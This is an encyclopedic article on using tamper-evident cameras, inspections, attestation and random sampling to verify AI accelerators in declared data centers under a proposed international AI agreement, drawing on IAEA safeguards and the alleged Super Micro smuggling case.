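# Camera surveillance of AI accelerators in declared data centers

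## What cameras are asked to prove in a declared data center

Camera surveillance of AI accelerators is a proposed method for checking compliance with an international agreement on artificial intelligence. Accelerators are processors built for training and running AI models, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells for data centers. States would report where their accelerators are, and inspectors would count them. Cameras would record the hardware between visits, so that moving it would leave a trace. The idea comes from nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, collected data from over 1,400 surveillance cameras in 2016 (Fournier, 2016, *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7*). No field test of treaty cameras in a data center appears to have been published, so judgments about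 their performance there are based on the nuclear experience, smuggling cases and calculation.

Hardware is worth tracking because it is the part of AI development that is hardest to copy or hide. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialized chips, and only a few companies make them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that if governments could account for nearly all AI chips and verify what those chips are doing, they could be confident that nobody is secretly running a dangerous project. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings because the world has tens of thousands of data centers, only a small fraction of which are likely to house AI chips, and new training methods may let several distant sites work as one. A missing chip is also hard to find, because from a distance it looks like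 any other computer part.

Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to track chips. The first uses security features on the chip to report its location, and in 2024 they estimated that secure versions were at least two years away. The second relies on physical inspection and a central register. They considered this technically feasible immediately but politically difficult, since it means letting foreign inspectors into data centers. Cameras support physical inspection where routine visits would be too rare to catch someone moving chips and using them elsewhere between visits.

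A data center is a building, or part of one, that mainly houses computers. It becomes a declared data center when a state reports it under an agreement and opens it to verification. The verifier is the international body or other party that checks compliance, and the host is the state or operator whose data center it checks. Scher and Thiergart assume that a host might be a state willing to spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks, so the verifier cannot take the host's word for anything that matters. The accelerators sit in racks, which are tall metal frames arranged in rows. Each rack holds removable trays that slide in like drawers and carry several accelerators each. A camera in the aisle shows only the outside of the trays, not the accelerators inside them.

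*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed draft of such a system. It would require every cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (the H100 is an Nvidia accelerator often used as a unit of measure) to be in a declared facility. States would submit a register of these clusters within 120 days, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until the agreement's technical body certified their destruction. Cameras would have to cover the time between updates to the register.

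### An example site

The camera calculations here use an imaginary site with 1,400 racks, each holding 18 trays of 4 accelerators, for a total of 25,200 trays and 100,800 accelerators. The 72 accelerators per rack match the GB200 NVL72, an Nvidia system that Scher and colleagues name among the clusters their draft would cover. The division into 18 trays of 4 is an assumption. Other designs divide the hardware differently, which changes how many objects a camera has to cover. With the eight-accelerator H100 servers that the draft also mentions, the same 100,800 accelerators would fill 12,600 removable units, half as many. A real verifier would have to record the layout of each rack model before counting anything.

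A site of this size would be among the very largest. Scher and colleagues think data centers with the capacity of more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, so there would be little doubt that the example site exists. The doubt would be about a small part of what it contains.

The thresholds in the draft can be used to estimate how small a loss the cameras need to help detect. Suppose that each accelerator equals one H100, which understates newer models. Five trays, or 0.02 percent of the site, then hold 20 accelerators, enough to exceed the limit for an undeclared cluster. But Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 arithmetic operations, the amount above which their draft prohibits a training run. To reach that amount in 30 days, a violator would need about 390 H100s, which would fill 98 trays, or 0.4 percent of the site. Several sites could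 each contribute a share. The cameras therefore need to help detect a loss of between a handful and a hundred of the site's 25,200 trays.

### Four claims

A recording of racks can support claims about how many items are present, which items they are, whether anything has changed since the last check, and whether anything has left the site. The verifier needs different evidence for each claim.

The number of accelerators is the simplest claim to check. If the cameras have a clear view of every slot, the verifier can count the occupied slots and compare the total with the register. But this counts only 25,200 front panels, and confirming that there are 100,800 accelerators behind them depends on someone having looked inside the trays or on a response from the hardware itself.

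Camera images are weakest as proof of an accelerator's identity. The verifier wants to know that the particular accelerators listed in the register are in the racks, rather than a cheaper model or a dummy (a non-working replica), but a camera can at best capture a label. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that serial numbers on chips and racks may be forgeable. They would use serial numbers for a first screening and confirm identity with attestation, a cryptographic answer from a powered-on chip that proves which chip it is.

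Nuclear inspectors divide the work in a similar way. Fournier notes that the IAEA's cameras record movement but cannot detect radiation, so the agency also runs about 160 unattended systems of radiation detectors and other sensors. The detectors characterize the material, and the photographs let an inspector see what caused a change in the readings. The parallel is limited because spent fuel emits radiation whether or not its owner cooperates, while an accelerator cannot respond to an attestation request without power.

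Cameras are best suited to showing that nothing has changed, because the images do not need to reveal what a tray contains. Suppose that inspectors open a tray on Monday, confirm that it holds four genuine accelerators and close it again. If every image until Friday shows the same tray in the same slot with nobody handling it, then the tray still holds the same four accelerators on Friday, provided that nothing happened between images or out of view. Safeguards inspectors call this unbroken record continuity of knowledge, and the verified list from which it starts is the baseline inventory. If the tray held dummies on Monday and the inspectors missed them, the inventory will still be wrong on Friday, even if the footage is flawless.

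Hardware in a working data center fails and technicians replace it, so "no change" has to mean no undeclared change. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them per year. At that rate, the example site would replace about 450 accelerators a year, more than one a day. Each replacement ends the unbroken record for one tray, and the verifier has to check the new part before a new record can begin.

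The claim that nothing has left applies to the whole building. An empty slot shows that a tray left its rack, but the tray may be on a repair bench, in a storeroom or on a truck. To rule out that it left the building, the verifier must either find it inside or control every exit. Scher and Thiergart suggest controlling the exits with portals, which are entrances and exits that all hardware must pass through and that the host and verifier monitor jointly. Portal footage can only be as convincing as the evidence that the building has no other opening large enough for a tray.

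### How a tamper-evident camera works

Data centers already have security cameras, and a host could in principle share their footage. Scher and Thiergart think it more likely that inspectors would install their own. The verifier needs a device it can trust even though the host controls the building, the electricity, the network and the staff who walk past the camera every day.

A tamper-evident camera leaves a detectable trace when someone interferes with the device or its recordings, but it does not have to withstand the attack. *Containment and Surveillance* (2021), a review of such safeguards techniques, gives two design requirements. The device must work without failure for as long as the inspectors are away, for example three months, and falsified data must be recognizable.

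The best model is the IAEA's Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS). *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)* (2014), a conference poster, reports that the agency developed it over more than five years with other inspectorates, member states and commercial vendors, and that it was in field use by October 2014. The account of its parts below draws mainly on *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (2012), training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, a United States government laboratory.

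The camera's housing keeps the image sensor, critical electronics and secret cryptographic keys together in a protected core. If someone breaks in, the housing destroys the keys, so the device can no longer produce images that inspectors will accept, even if the lens and sensor still work. Seals and special paint on the outside give visiting inspectors a second way to notice an attempted break-in.

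**Image capture.** The camera takes still pictures at a set interval, which in IAEA use runs from one second to ten minutes or more. Gabor Hadfi, then head of the IAEA's surveillance team, told Fournier that still pictures save battery power and are easier to analyze than film. An electronic seal can also trigger a picture, so that the camera records a door or container as someone opens it.

The camera signs each image before the image leaves the device. It condenses the image data into a short string and processes that string with a private key unique to that camera. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether the signature fits the image, and even the slightest alteration to the image makes the check fail. The inspectorate issues the certificate that ties the public key to the camera, so a host that installs its own camera cannot pass off its pictures as the inspectorate's.

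The camera then encrypts the signed image so that outsiders cannot view it. The data center's host also has an interest in encryption, since the images would show the layout of a valuable and possibly secret facility.

**Clock.** A signature protects the content of an image but does not show when it was taken. To record that, the camera has to write the time into the data before signing, using a clock that the host cannot set. *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance*, a 2014 Sandia paper by Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues, points out that the owner of an ordinary wall clock in the monitored room can make it show any time. A camera that took the time from the host's network would have the same weakness. A trusted clock also helps to expose deletions. Each signed image remains valid after someone destroys the ones next to it, but a camera set to take one picture a minute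 should produce 1,440 a day, so a reviewer can see from the timestamps where the series breaks off.

**Power and storage.** The more often accidental breaks in the record occur, the easier it is to hide a deliberate one among them, so the NGSS has backup batteries in both the camera and the cabinet that serves it. The camera keeps its images on an internal memory card, and the system copies them to a second card and to a pair of mirrored drives in a tamper-indicating cabinet. Cutting a cable stops the copying but does not erase the record. The camera also sends regular messages about its condition.

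The IAEA either receives surveillance data over a secure link in real time or has inspectors review it on site. If inspectors collect a data center's recordings every three months, they may learn of a removal long after the hardware has gone into use elsewhere. A live link shortens the delay to the time the review takes, but the host has to accept a permanent outgoing connection from a building that may hold some of its most closely guarded software. The connection is encrypted, so the host cannot read what is being sent.

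All of this protects the image from the sensor onward. A valid signature shows which device made the image and, with a trusted clock, when, but it does not show that the scene was genuine. Baldwin and colleagues point out that someone could place a photograph of the scene in front of the lens, and the camera would sign its picture of the photograph. They suggest placing each camera in another's field of view, so that anyone who approaches one camera appears on another's recording. Avellar and Grunewald recommend the same arrangement for data centers.

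They also found that IAEA-grade cameras are not currently for sale on the open market. The most suitable commercial model they identified, the Axis Q6078-E, has a security chip and digital certificates, but they could not confirm that it embeds the time or location in its recordings. A verifier that needed cameras soon would have to borrow from the nuclear inspectorates or add any missing features itself. Developing a camera from scratch would probably be slow, since the NGSS took five years.

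### Cameras in existing proposals

Scher and Thiergart give cameras the widest role. They want cameras to focus on the chips and show that nobody removes, adds or modifies any to get around the agreement. Their examples include substituting unauthorized chips and changing the network connections, whose capacity an agreement might restrict so that groups of chips cannot join in one large training run. Removal is easier to detect than modification, because a removed tray leaves an empty slot until someone fills it, while a modified tray may look the same as before once the technician has closed it. The camera can record the technician opening the tray, but the verifier has to find out by other means what happened inside.

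The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues uses cameras to help check what chips are doing, rather than where they are. Article VII, which aims to rule out prohibited training, lists "tamper-proof cameras" as one of six methods. The others are in-person inspectors; measurements of power, heat and network traffic; mechanisms on the chips; declarations of workloads; and reruns of declared workloads to check whether the declarations were true. Article V, which deals with the chips' location, relies on registers, advance notice of transfers and inspections.

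A camera can help detect the training of a new model only indirectly, because a rack that is training a new model can look just like one that is running an old model. It can provide evidence that nothing has changed, for example that the cables are still as the inspectors left them, or that nobody has reconnected hardware that the agreement requires to stay off. The IAEA's equipment is designed to reveal tampering, so calling it "tamper-proof" overstates what it does.

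Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found cameras in five of them. This count is limited support for cameras, since Scher is the first author of two of the five, and counting proposals doesn't measure how well cameras would work. It is more informative that all five also include on-site inspectors, so none would use cameras in place of people. Koopmanschap and Barten classify cameras as a way to verify chip activity and write that cameras would monitor the workload together with other measures. For the reasons just given, the other measures would have to do most of the monitoring.

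Avellar and Grunewald also rate how effectively inspection methods verify that chips exported under United States export controls are still at the authorized location. They rate on-site inspection "high", meaning that it is difficult to evade for adversaries ranging from small brokers to well-resourced entities with links to a state. They rate remote video inspection "medium", meaning that it provides meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor can get around it. They describe both ratings as their own qualitative judgment, and neither is based on tests.

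The "medium" rating may be too high for a treaty, where the host is a state and would be at the top of Avellar and Grunewald's range of adversaries. It may also be too low, because they have in mind a cheaper alternative to a visit, in which company staff show racks, labels and serial numbers to a remote auditor. Video alone then has to establish the number and identity of the hardware, which is what it does worst. Treaty cameras would start recording after inspectors had counted and identified the hardware in person, and would only have to show that it had not changed. Avellar and Grunewald mention remote video as a possible follow-up to an on-site inspection, but they don't rate that combination separately.

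## Making the first count when accelerators look alike

Even flawless footage cannot correct a wrong baseline inventory, so the first count has to find any dummies already in place. Suppose the host of the example site declares 25,200 trays, but 98 are dummies because the genuine trays are already running in a secret building. If the inspectors accept the list, the 392 missing accelerators will never show up as a change.

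The mistake is unlikely to be discovered by accident. The host decides which trays its technicians open, and it has no reason to send anyone to a dummy. The lack of repairs wouldn't look unusual either, because at the failure rate in the American study mentioned above, 392 genuine accelerators would need fewer than two replacements a year.

### What an outside view reveals

From the aisle, an inspector can see how many of a rack's slots are occupied, how the cables run and which status lights are on. A tray's front panel also has a label and a pattern of ports and handles, which may identify the product line. With the tray's lid off, the inspector can count the accelerator modules, although coolers usually cover the processors. Removing a cooler exposes the chip package (the housing around the silicon) and the manufacturer's markings on it, but this takes time and could damage a working part.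 Even then, the markings are only another kind of label, and the package hides the circuits.

Different models can look the same at several of these levels. Nvidia announced in 2023 that boards carrying its H200 accelerator would be compatible with systems designed for the H100, so server makers can offer either model in the same chassis. The main difference is memory, 141 gigabytes on the H200 against 80 on the usual H100, which isn't visible from the aisle. The H800 is even more similar to the H100. Nvidia made this version of the H100, with slower connections to other chips, for the Chinese market after the United States restricted exports in 2022.

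A host could exploit the resemblance in two ways, and the number of trays would be correct in both. It could declare H100s and install the more capable H200s. Or it could declare H200s, send them elsewhere and fill the slots with a cheaper model.

The declared number of accelerators could also be wrong. If 1,000 of the example site's trays held two accelerators instead of four, the declared total would be 2,000 too high, but the front panels would look the same.

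Labels can also mislead inspectors about genuine hardware. Bloomberg's *US Detains Two Men Accused of Smuggling Nvidia AI Gear to China* (2025) describes a US case in which a smuggling network allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels on H100 and H200 chips with those of a fictional brand, "Sandkyan". A treaty host could do the same to pass off undeclared accelerators in a declared building as ordinary equipment. Inspectors therefore need to check some of the hardware that the host says is not an accelerator.

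### The Super Micro case

US prosecutors say that smugglers have already used large numbers of replicas to deceive inspectors of AI hardware. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges in March 2026 against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Liaw co-founded an American server manufacturer and sat on its board, Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Sun was an outside broker. The department did not name the manufacturer, but *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) confirmed that all three were associated with Supermicro. What follows is the prosecution's account, which has not been tested at trial.

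According to the department, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while pretending to be their final user. A logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes, and they went on to customers in China without the export license that US law requires. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly took this route between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

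When the manufacturer's compliance staff wanted to see the servers, the defendants allegedly staged thousands of dummy servers where the buyer claimed to be storing its purchases. The department published photographs of some of the dummies in a rented warehouse, ready for a company audit in August 2025. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, adds that Chang helped manage the auditors' access and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. He also allegedly helped produce false leases to make the buyer appear to have enough data-center space for everything it had ordered.

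The US Commerce Department carried out its own check in December 2025. Beforehand, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies at a warehouse, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes, and repacked the dummies in the manufacturer's packaging. Avellar and Grunewald, who also draw on the indictment, write that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

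Surveillance cameras in the warehouse recorded the work with the hair dryer, and the Justice Department released stills from the footage without saying who ran the cameras or when anyone first looked at the recordings. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* traces the scene to footage cited in the indictment, which prosecutors filed on March 17, 2026, so someone had examined the recordings within about four months. It is unknown whether anyone did so before the inspector arrived, and the department did not say whether the inspector recognized the replicas.

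Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The report does not specify which details of the warehouse scene he admitted. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that his sentencing is set for September 2027 and that Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, reports that his trial will begin in March 2027. The company is not a defendant. Its board announced in August 2026 that an internal investigation had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, though Gerut notes that the board gave few details.

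If the allegations are true, a private smuggling ring produced far more replicas than the 98 trays enough for a serious violation at the example site. A state could afford better replicas, with working fans, status lights and heaters that imitate the power use of real accelerators. But the smugglers had an advantage that a data-center operator lacks, because their servers were supposedly in storage and nobody would have expected them to be switched on.

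The case is weaker evidence for cameras than it appears. The footage is damaging because the cameras were already running during the preparations. A verifier making a first count has no earlier recordings of its own, and a host that wanted to install dummies would finish before the inspectors arrived.

### The counting procedure

Avellar and Grunewald set out steps for inspecting exported chips that a treaty verifier could adapt. Before the visit, the operator submits an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. The inspectors compare the inventory with the rack map to learn which tray should be in which slot. They then walk the aisles to find crude errors, such as an empty slot that the map shows as full.

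The verifier cannot detect a consistent lie by comparing these documents, because the host wrote both. The verifier also needs records from elsewhere, above all the manufacturer's list of what it sold and to whom. Avellar and Grunewald suggest tracing a random sample of chips through contracts, transport papers and delivery records. They rate such document checks as low in effectiveness because companies can forge papers. The Super Micro case, for example, involved allegedly false leases.

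Next, the verifier selects trays at random. Testing only racks that the host suggested, or those nearest the door, would reveal little about the rest. The selection has to stay secret until the hardware can no longer be moved. If 252 of the 25,200 trays are dummies and the verifier selects 300, the sample will contain about three dummies. A host that knew the selection a day early could swap them overnight for genuine trays from the secret building. The host, in turn, may worry that the verifier will use a supposedly random draw to reach one particular machine. Each side can contribute a secret number and let the combination determine the selection, so that neither controls the result.

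The host's technicians then switch off each selected tray, pull it out and open it while the inspectors watch. This reveals empty shells, missing modules and undeclared accelerators. It does not reliably distinguish a genuine module from a good replica, or from another model under the same type of cooler.

With the tray open, the inspectors compare the serial numbers with the register. This is quick and catches clerical errors, duplicate entries and careless substitutions. But a matching sticker proves little, as the hair dryer example shows. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check labels for signs of tampering and to physically probe the equipment to confirm that it works. A running accelerator can also report its serial number through software, but the host controls that software.

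#### Attestation

The inspector can get the strongest evidence of identity by switching the tray on again and requesting attestation. Each modern AI chip contains a unique secret key. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. An answer recorded earlier is useless because the random number is different every time. A genuine tray at the example site should produce four valid answers from four different accelerators, all listed in the register for that slot. A cheaper model or a replica cannot produce these answers.

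An answer proves that the right chip received the question, but not that the chip is in the tray. A dummy could contain a small communication device that passes the question to the genuine accelerator in the secret building and returns its answer. The inspectors can make this difficult by unplugging the tray's other data connections, attaching their own equipment directly and shielding the tray against radio signals. They can also time the reply. A signal travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so relaying the question to a building 100 kilometers away adds at least one millisecond to the round trip. If the building is only one kilometer away, the minimum added delay is 0.01 milliseconds, which ordinary variation in the chip's response time may conceal.

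A host might also extract the key from a genuine accelerator and copy it to a cheap device. Since every accelerator has its own key, the host would have to do this 392 times to cover for 98 missing trays. That would strongly deter a smuggler, but less so a state prepared to spend billions of dollars. The count also depends on the manufacturer's records. A government with power over the manufacturer could in principle make it register keys for accelerators that do not exist, and the other parties to the agreement would need a way to rule this out.

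Broken accelerators cannot respond, but the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would still count them. If inspectors accepted "broken" as a reason for failing to respond, a host could claim that every dummy was broken. The verifier would have to examine unresponsive parts another way or leave them out of the verified total.

For those parts, and for a few working ones, the verifier could require a laboratory examination. Avellar and Grunewald propose a similar method for export controls, which they rate as highly effective. The owner of a randomly chosen chip would have 24 to 48 hours to send it to a US embassy or other US office, where trained staff would look for replicas and for identifiers moved from one chip to another. Treaty inspectors could carry the selected accelerators out themselves, so that the host would have no chance to swap them on the way. The host would need spare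 parts to keep working, and it might object to handing over hardware that had recently processed secret data.

### How many trays to test

Ideally, inspectors would attest every accelerator at a large site, and software might eventually make it routine to do this remotely. Opening every tray would take far longer, so inspectors have to decide how large a sample they need.

Let *N* be the number of trays at the site, *d* the number of dummies and *n* the number of trays that the inspectors test. A randomly selected tray is genuine with probability 1 − *d*/*N*. If the sample is small compared with the site, the probability that all *n* trays are genuine is about (1 − *d*/*N*)^*n*. The probability of finding at least one dummy is therefore

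1 − (1 − *d*/*N*)^*n*

If 1 percent of the trays are dummies, the inspectors need 299 tests for a 95 percent chance of finding one. This number hardly depends on the size of the site. A data center ten times as large would also need about 300 tests if 1 percent of its trays were dummies.

A violator may need far fewer dummies than that. With only 25 at the example site, the formula gives about 3,020 tests. This is slightly too many, because the formula assumes the inspectors might select the same tray twice. They actually set each tested tray aside, so each genuine tray they remove raises the chance that the next one is a dummy. The first dummy escapes selection with probability (*N* − *n*)/*N*, the second with probability (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1), and so on through all 25. The product of these fractions is the exact chance of missing every dummy, which falls to 5 percent after about 2,850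 tests.

The table applies the exact method to the example site. The rows for 5 and 98 trays use the two thresholds calculated earlier. Five trays hold enough accelerators to exceed the limit for an undeclared cluster, and 98 hold enough for a prohibited training run in 30 days.

| Dummy trays | Missing accelerators | Tests for a 95% chance of finding one | Share of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | about 11,400 | 45% |
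| 25 | 100 | about 2,850 | 11% |
| 98 | 392 | about 760 | 3% |
| 252 | 1,008 | about 300 | 1.2% |

A sample of 300 can thus adequately detect a crude deception but is poor at detecting a small one. It would find at least one of 98 dummies about 69 percent of the time, and at least one of 25 only about 26 percent of the time. Those odds may still deter some hosts, since a single dummy is hard to explain as an accident, but a host that expected only mild consequences might take the risk.

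Testing time grows in proportion to the number of tests. If one team needed 20 minutes per tray, which is an assumption and not a measurement, 300 tests would take 100 hours of work and 2,850 would take 950. Five teams working eight hours a day would finish 300 tests in two and a half days and 2,850 in almost five working weeks. The host would also lose the use of each tray during its test, and possibly of other trays that work with it.

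These figures assume that a test always recognizes a dummy. If it did so only half the time, the inspectors would need about 600 tests instead of 300 in the 1 percent case. If the inspectors only read stickers and the stickers were well forged, a larger sample would not help. Examining 300 trays thoroughly is therefore more useful than glancing at all 25,200.

The number of tests needed also depends on how the dummies are distributed. A host that wants to remove 100 accelerators can empty 25 whole trays or take one accelerator from each of 100 trays. The second option creates four times as many faulty trays, so about 740 tests are enough if the inspectors check all four positions in each tray they test. A careful host would therefore concentrate its dummies in as few trays as possible.

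### Counting by video

Inspectors could also direct the count remotely. Avellar and Grunewald describe an "auditor-directed video walkthrough", in which the operator's staff carry a camera through the building while an auditor tells them where to go, which racks or servers to open and which serial numbers to show. Staff may have to hold up a code that the auditor has just given them, which makes it harder to play a prepared recording. The video carries signed times and locations, and the auditor compares what it shows with the inventory.

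Random selection works as well over video as in person, so the sampling formula still applies. But each test is weaker, because the auditor cannot touch the equipment, attach a trusted device or see what is happening behind the person with the camera. Avellar and Grunewald warn that software that generates video in real time could replace the feed with fake footage of a compliant facility. They think signed metadata makes this harder but does not fully protect against it.

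Attestation loses some of its value too, because the host's staff connect the tray and the auditor cannot rule out a relay. Measuring response times could make up for part of the loss. Avellar and Grunewald describe a system in which trusted servers at known locations send messages to a chip and use the delay to estimate where it is. They report that developers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and that Nvidia is working on its own, reportedly to appear first on its Blackwell chips. Such a system could show that an accelerator is in roughly the right region, but not that it is in the tray on the screen. Avellar and Grunewald add that an adversary could distort the estimate by using faster connections or taking control of the servers.

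They give walkthroughs the same "medium" rating as remote video inspections, below on-site visits. The difference between a walkthrough and an on-site visit matters more for a first count than for a routine check. A walkthrough seems better suited to later, narrower questions, such as whether a particular tray is back in its slot after a repair. For the first count, a verifier dealing with a state would have good reason to insist on being in the room.

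### From the count to the recording

The inspectors' findings hold only for the moment of each test. The cameras have to be running and sending images with valid signatures before the inspectors leave, or the host could swap trays before surveillance begins. At a large site where the count takes weeks, even that is too late, because the host could put dummies into rows the inspectors have finished and move the genuine trays out while the teams work elsewhere. It would be safer to install the cameras and start watching the exits before announcing which trays will be tested.

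The inspectors should also photograph each rack when they finish, so that reviewers can compare later images with a dated picture. Avellar and Grunewald recommend photographs that record the time and location for the same purpose, and copies of the matching inventory records.

The inspectors know what is in the 300 trays they opened and attested. For the other 24,900, they have only a statistical conclusion. If 1 percent or more of the site's trays had been dummies, the sample would very probably have included one. Unbroken camera footage can keep both findings valid for months, but it cannot strengthen the statistical one. If the footage breaks off, the inspectors may have to count again.

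## Watching the racks for changes

After the count, the cameras have to show that every tray stays where the inspectors left it. The verifier must first decide what kind of change the images need to reveal, because this determines where the cameras go, how much detail they must capture and how often they should record.

### What has to be visible

An empty slot reveals a removal only until someone fills it, and a careful host would insert a dummy immediately. The images before and after would then look the same. The only evidence would be an image of someone handling the tray, so the cameras have to record the removal as it happens.

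Staff might be able to remove accelerators without taking the whole tray. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers* describes a demonstration of Vera Rubin, a recent Nvidia system, in which a board with two accelerators slid in and out within seconds. The tray contains only two cables, whereas cables and hoses cluttered the previous generation. A technician could perhaps pull a tray partly out, swap the boards and push it back. To catch this, the cameras would have to record the tray while it was open.

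Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls for continuous monitoring of everyone who enters a data center and of the devices they touch there. To meet this requirement, a camera has to show which rack, and preferably which slot, each person touches, not just that someone walked down the aisle.

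Changes are harder to spot in a busy place. *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*, a 2011 IAEA handbook, says that cameras work best in storage areas where few activities could be mistaken for a removal, such as spent fuel ponds. A data center is busier than a spent fuel pond, but probably quieter than most factories. At the failure rate used earlier, a row of ten racks at the example site would have about three accelerator failures a year. Technicians will open the racks more often than that, because they also replace drives, cables and network parts, but most images of most rows should show no activity.

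### Where the cameras go

Data centers usually arrange racks in parallel rows, with the fronts of two rows facing each other across an aisle that supplies cool air. The backs face another aisle, which collects the hot air. Many operators enclose this hot aisle with panels and doors. HPE lists the rack used for Nvidia's NVL72 systems as 0.6 meters wide, 2.3 meters high and 1.15 meters deep. The example site used in the calculations here has 140 rows of ten racks, with an assumed row length of 6 meters and an assumed front aisle width of 1.2 meters.

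The fronts of the racks matter most, because the trays come out there. According to Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray*, a service manual page for the GB300 NVL72, the technician opens two handles and slides the tray forward. The connectors for coolant and for the links between accelerators are at the back of the tray. The rack's own pipes and connectors sit behind them and should block removal from the rear, though inspectors would have to confirm this for each rack model.

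Cameras behind the racks would mainly help to detect rewiring, if the agreement restricts network connections. Their view would be poor because every rack has coolant pipes as well as cables, and both can hide what is behind them. The pipes are needed because liquid removes about 90 percent of this system's heat and air removes the other 10 percent, according to Lenovo Press. If the verifier only needs to know whether anyone went behind the racks, watching or sealing the hot aisle doors is cheaper. During visits, inspectors could check the panels and pipes with a laser scanner that maps the room in three dimensions and compares the result with earlier scans. IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards* describes this type of scanner.

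Front rack doors obstruct a camera's view of the trays. A rack of this type draws 135 kilowatts, and air has to carry away 10 percent of that, or 13.5 kilowatts, as heat. Any front door has to let this air through, so it is probably perforated metal, and a camera would record the trays through small holes. The host could remove the doors or fit a more open mesh. Otherwise, the verifier may only get images that show when a door is open and who is standing at it.

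A camera on the ceiling above the aisle is out of the staff's way, and people rarely block its view completely. It shows a pulled-out tray well, because the tray reaches across much of the aisle. It is worse at showing whether the slots are full, because it looks almost straight down the fronts of the racks. The IAEA also mounts cameras high up in reactor halls, but those overlook a large open space, while the trays here are in vertical walls of racks only 1.2 meters apart.

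A camera at the end of the row records everyone who enters the aisle and any cart or lift they bring. But a person standing close to the lens can hide everything farther away, and the distant racks appear only as narrow strips.

A camera on the front of the row across the aisle faces the trays directly and gives the clearest view of the slots. But it is so close to them that people easily block its view. A technician half a meter wide who stands 0.9 meters from the lens hides about 0.67 meters of the racks behind them, which is more than the width of one rack and probably includes the one the technician is working on. The camera is also attached to the host's equipment, so staff may have good reasons to move it.

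A second camera at a different point along the row can see past the technician from the side. The IAEA handbook describes two or more cameras as typical for a storage area. Curtis and Myjak (2016), in *A Radiation-Triggered Surveillance System for UF6 Cylinder Monitoring*, also recommend at least two for monitoring uranium cylinders at enrichment plants, in case one fails, loses its view or gets knocked out of position. With two cameras for each of its 140 rows, the example site needs 280. Because facing rows carry each other's cameras, each camera also appears in images from across the aisle. This satisfies the anti-tampering rule that Avellar and Grunewald recommend. Cameras at the ends of the aisles would also be useful, but the figures below exclude them.

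Avellar and Grunewald also suggest using the laser curtain, a nuclear verification tool that combines cameras with laser scanners to create a virtual perimeter around guarded items. Along a row of racks, it could detect a tray sliding into the aisle even if a technician blocked the cameras' view. The host would then have to deceive two types of sensor. But the scanner would also detect every arm reaching into a rack, so it would not by itself distinguish a theft from a repair.

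### How much detail the images need

Suppose a camera produces images 3,840 pixels wide, and each image covers a full row of ten racks. The row is 6 meters long, so the image has 3,840 / 6 = 640 pixels per meter. The layout of the example site matches the GB300 NVL72, for which NVIDIA's *Appendix B* lists 18 trays per rack. Lenovo's *Technical specifications* lists four accelerators per tray and a tray height of one rack unit, or about 44 millimeters. At 640 pixels per meter, the front of a tray is about 28 pixels high, so an empty slot should be easy to notice. Serial numbers would be unreadable, because a label character 3 millimeters high would be only about 2 pixels high in the image.

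The current international guideline for such choices is the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2025), usually cited as IEC 62676-4. *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2025* (2025), a white paper from the camera manufacturer Axis, summarizes the standard's seven levels of detail. The right-hand column below adds the height of a tray front at each level.

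| Level | Pixels per meter | What a viewer can do | Tray front in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overview | 20 | tell whether an object is moving | 1 |
| Outline | 40 | tell which way it is moving | 2 |
| Discern | 80 | tell people, vehicles and animals apart | 4 |
| Perceive | 125 | follow objects and their movements | 6 |
| Characterize | 250 | describe a person's type, gait and behavior | 11 |
| Validate | 500 | recognize a known person, read a license plate | 22 |
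| Scrutinize | 1,500 | establish a person's identity with high certainty | 66 |

The planned 640 pixels per meter is above the "validate" level, so reviewers could probably recognize employees they already know. This would help the verifier check the people in the aisle against a list of authorized technicians, but the host may object to having its staff recorded in such detail.

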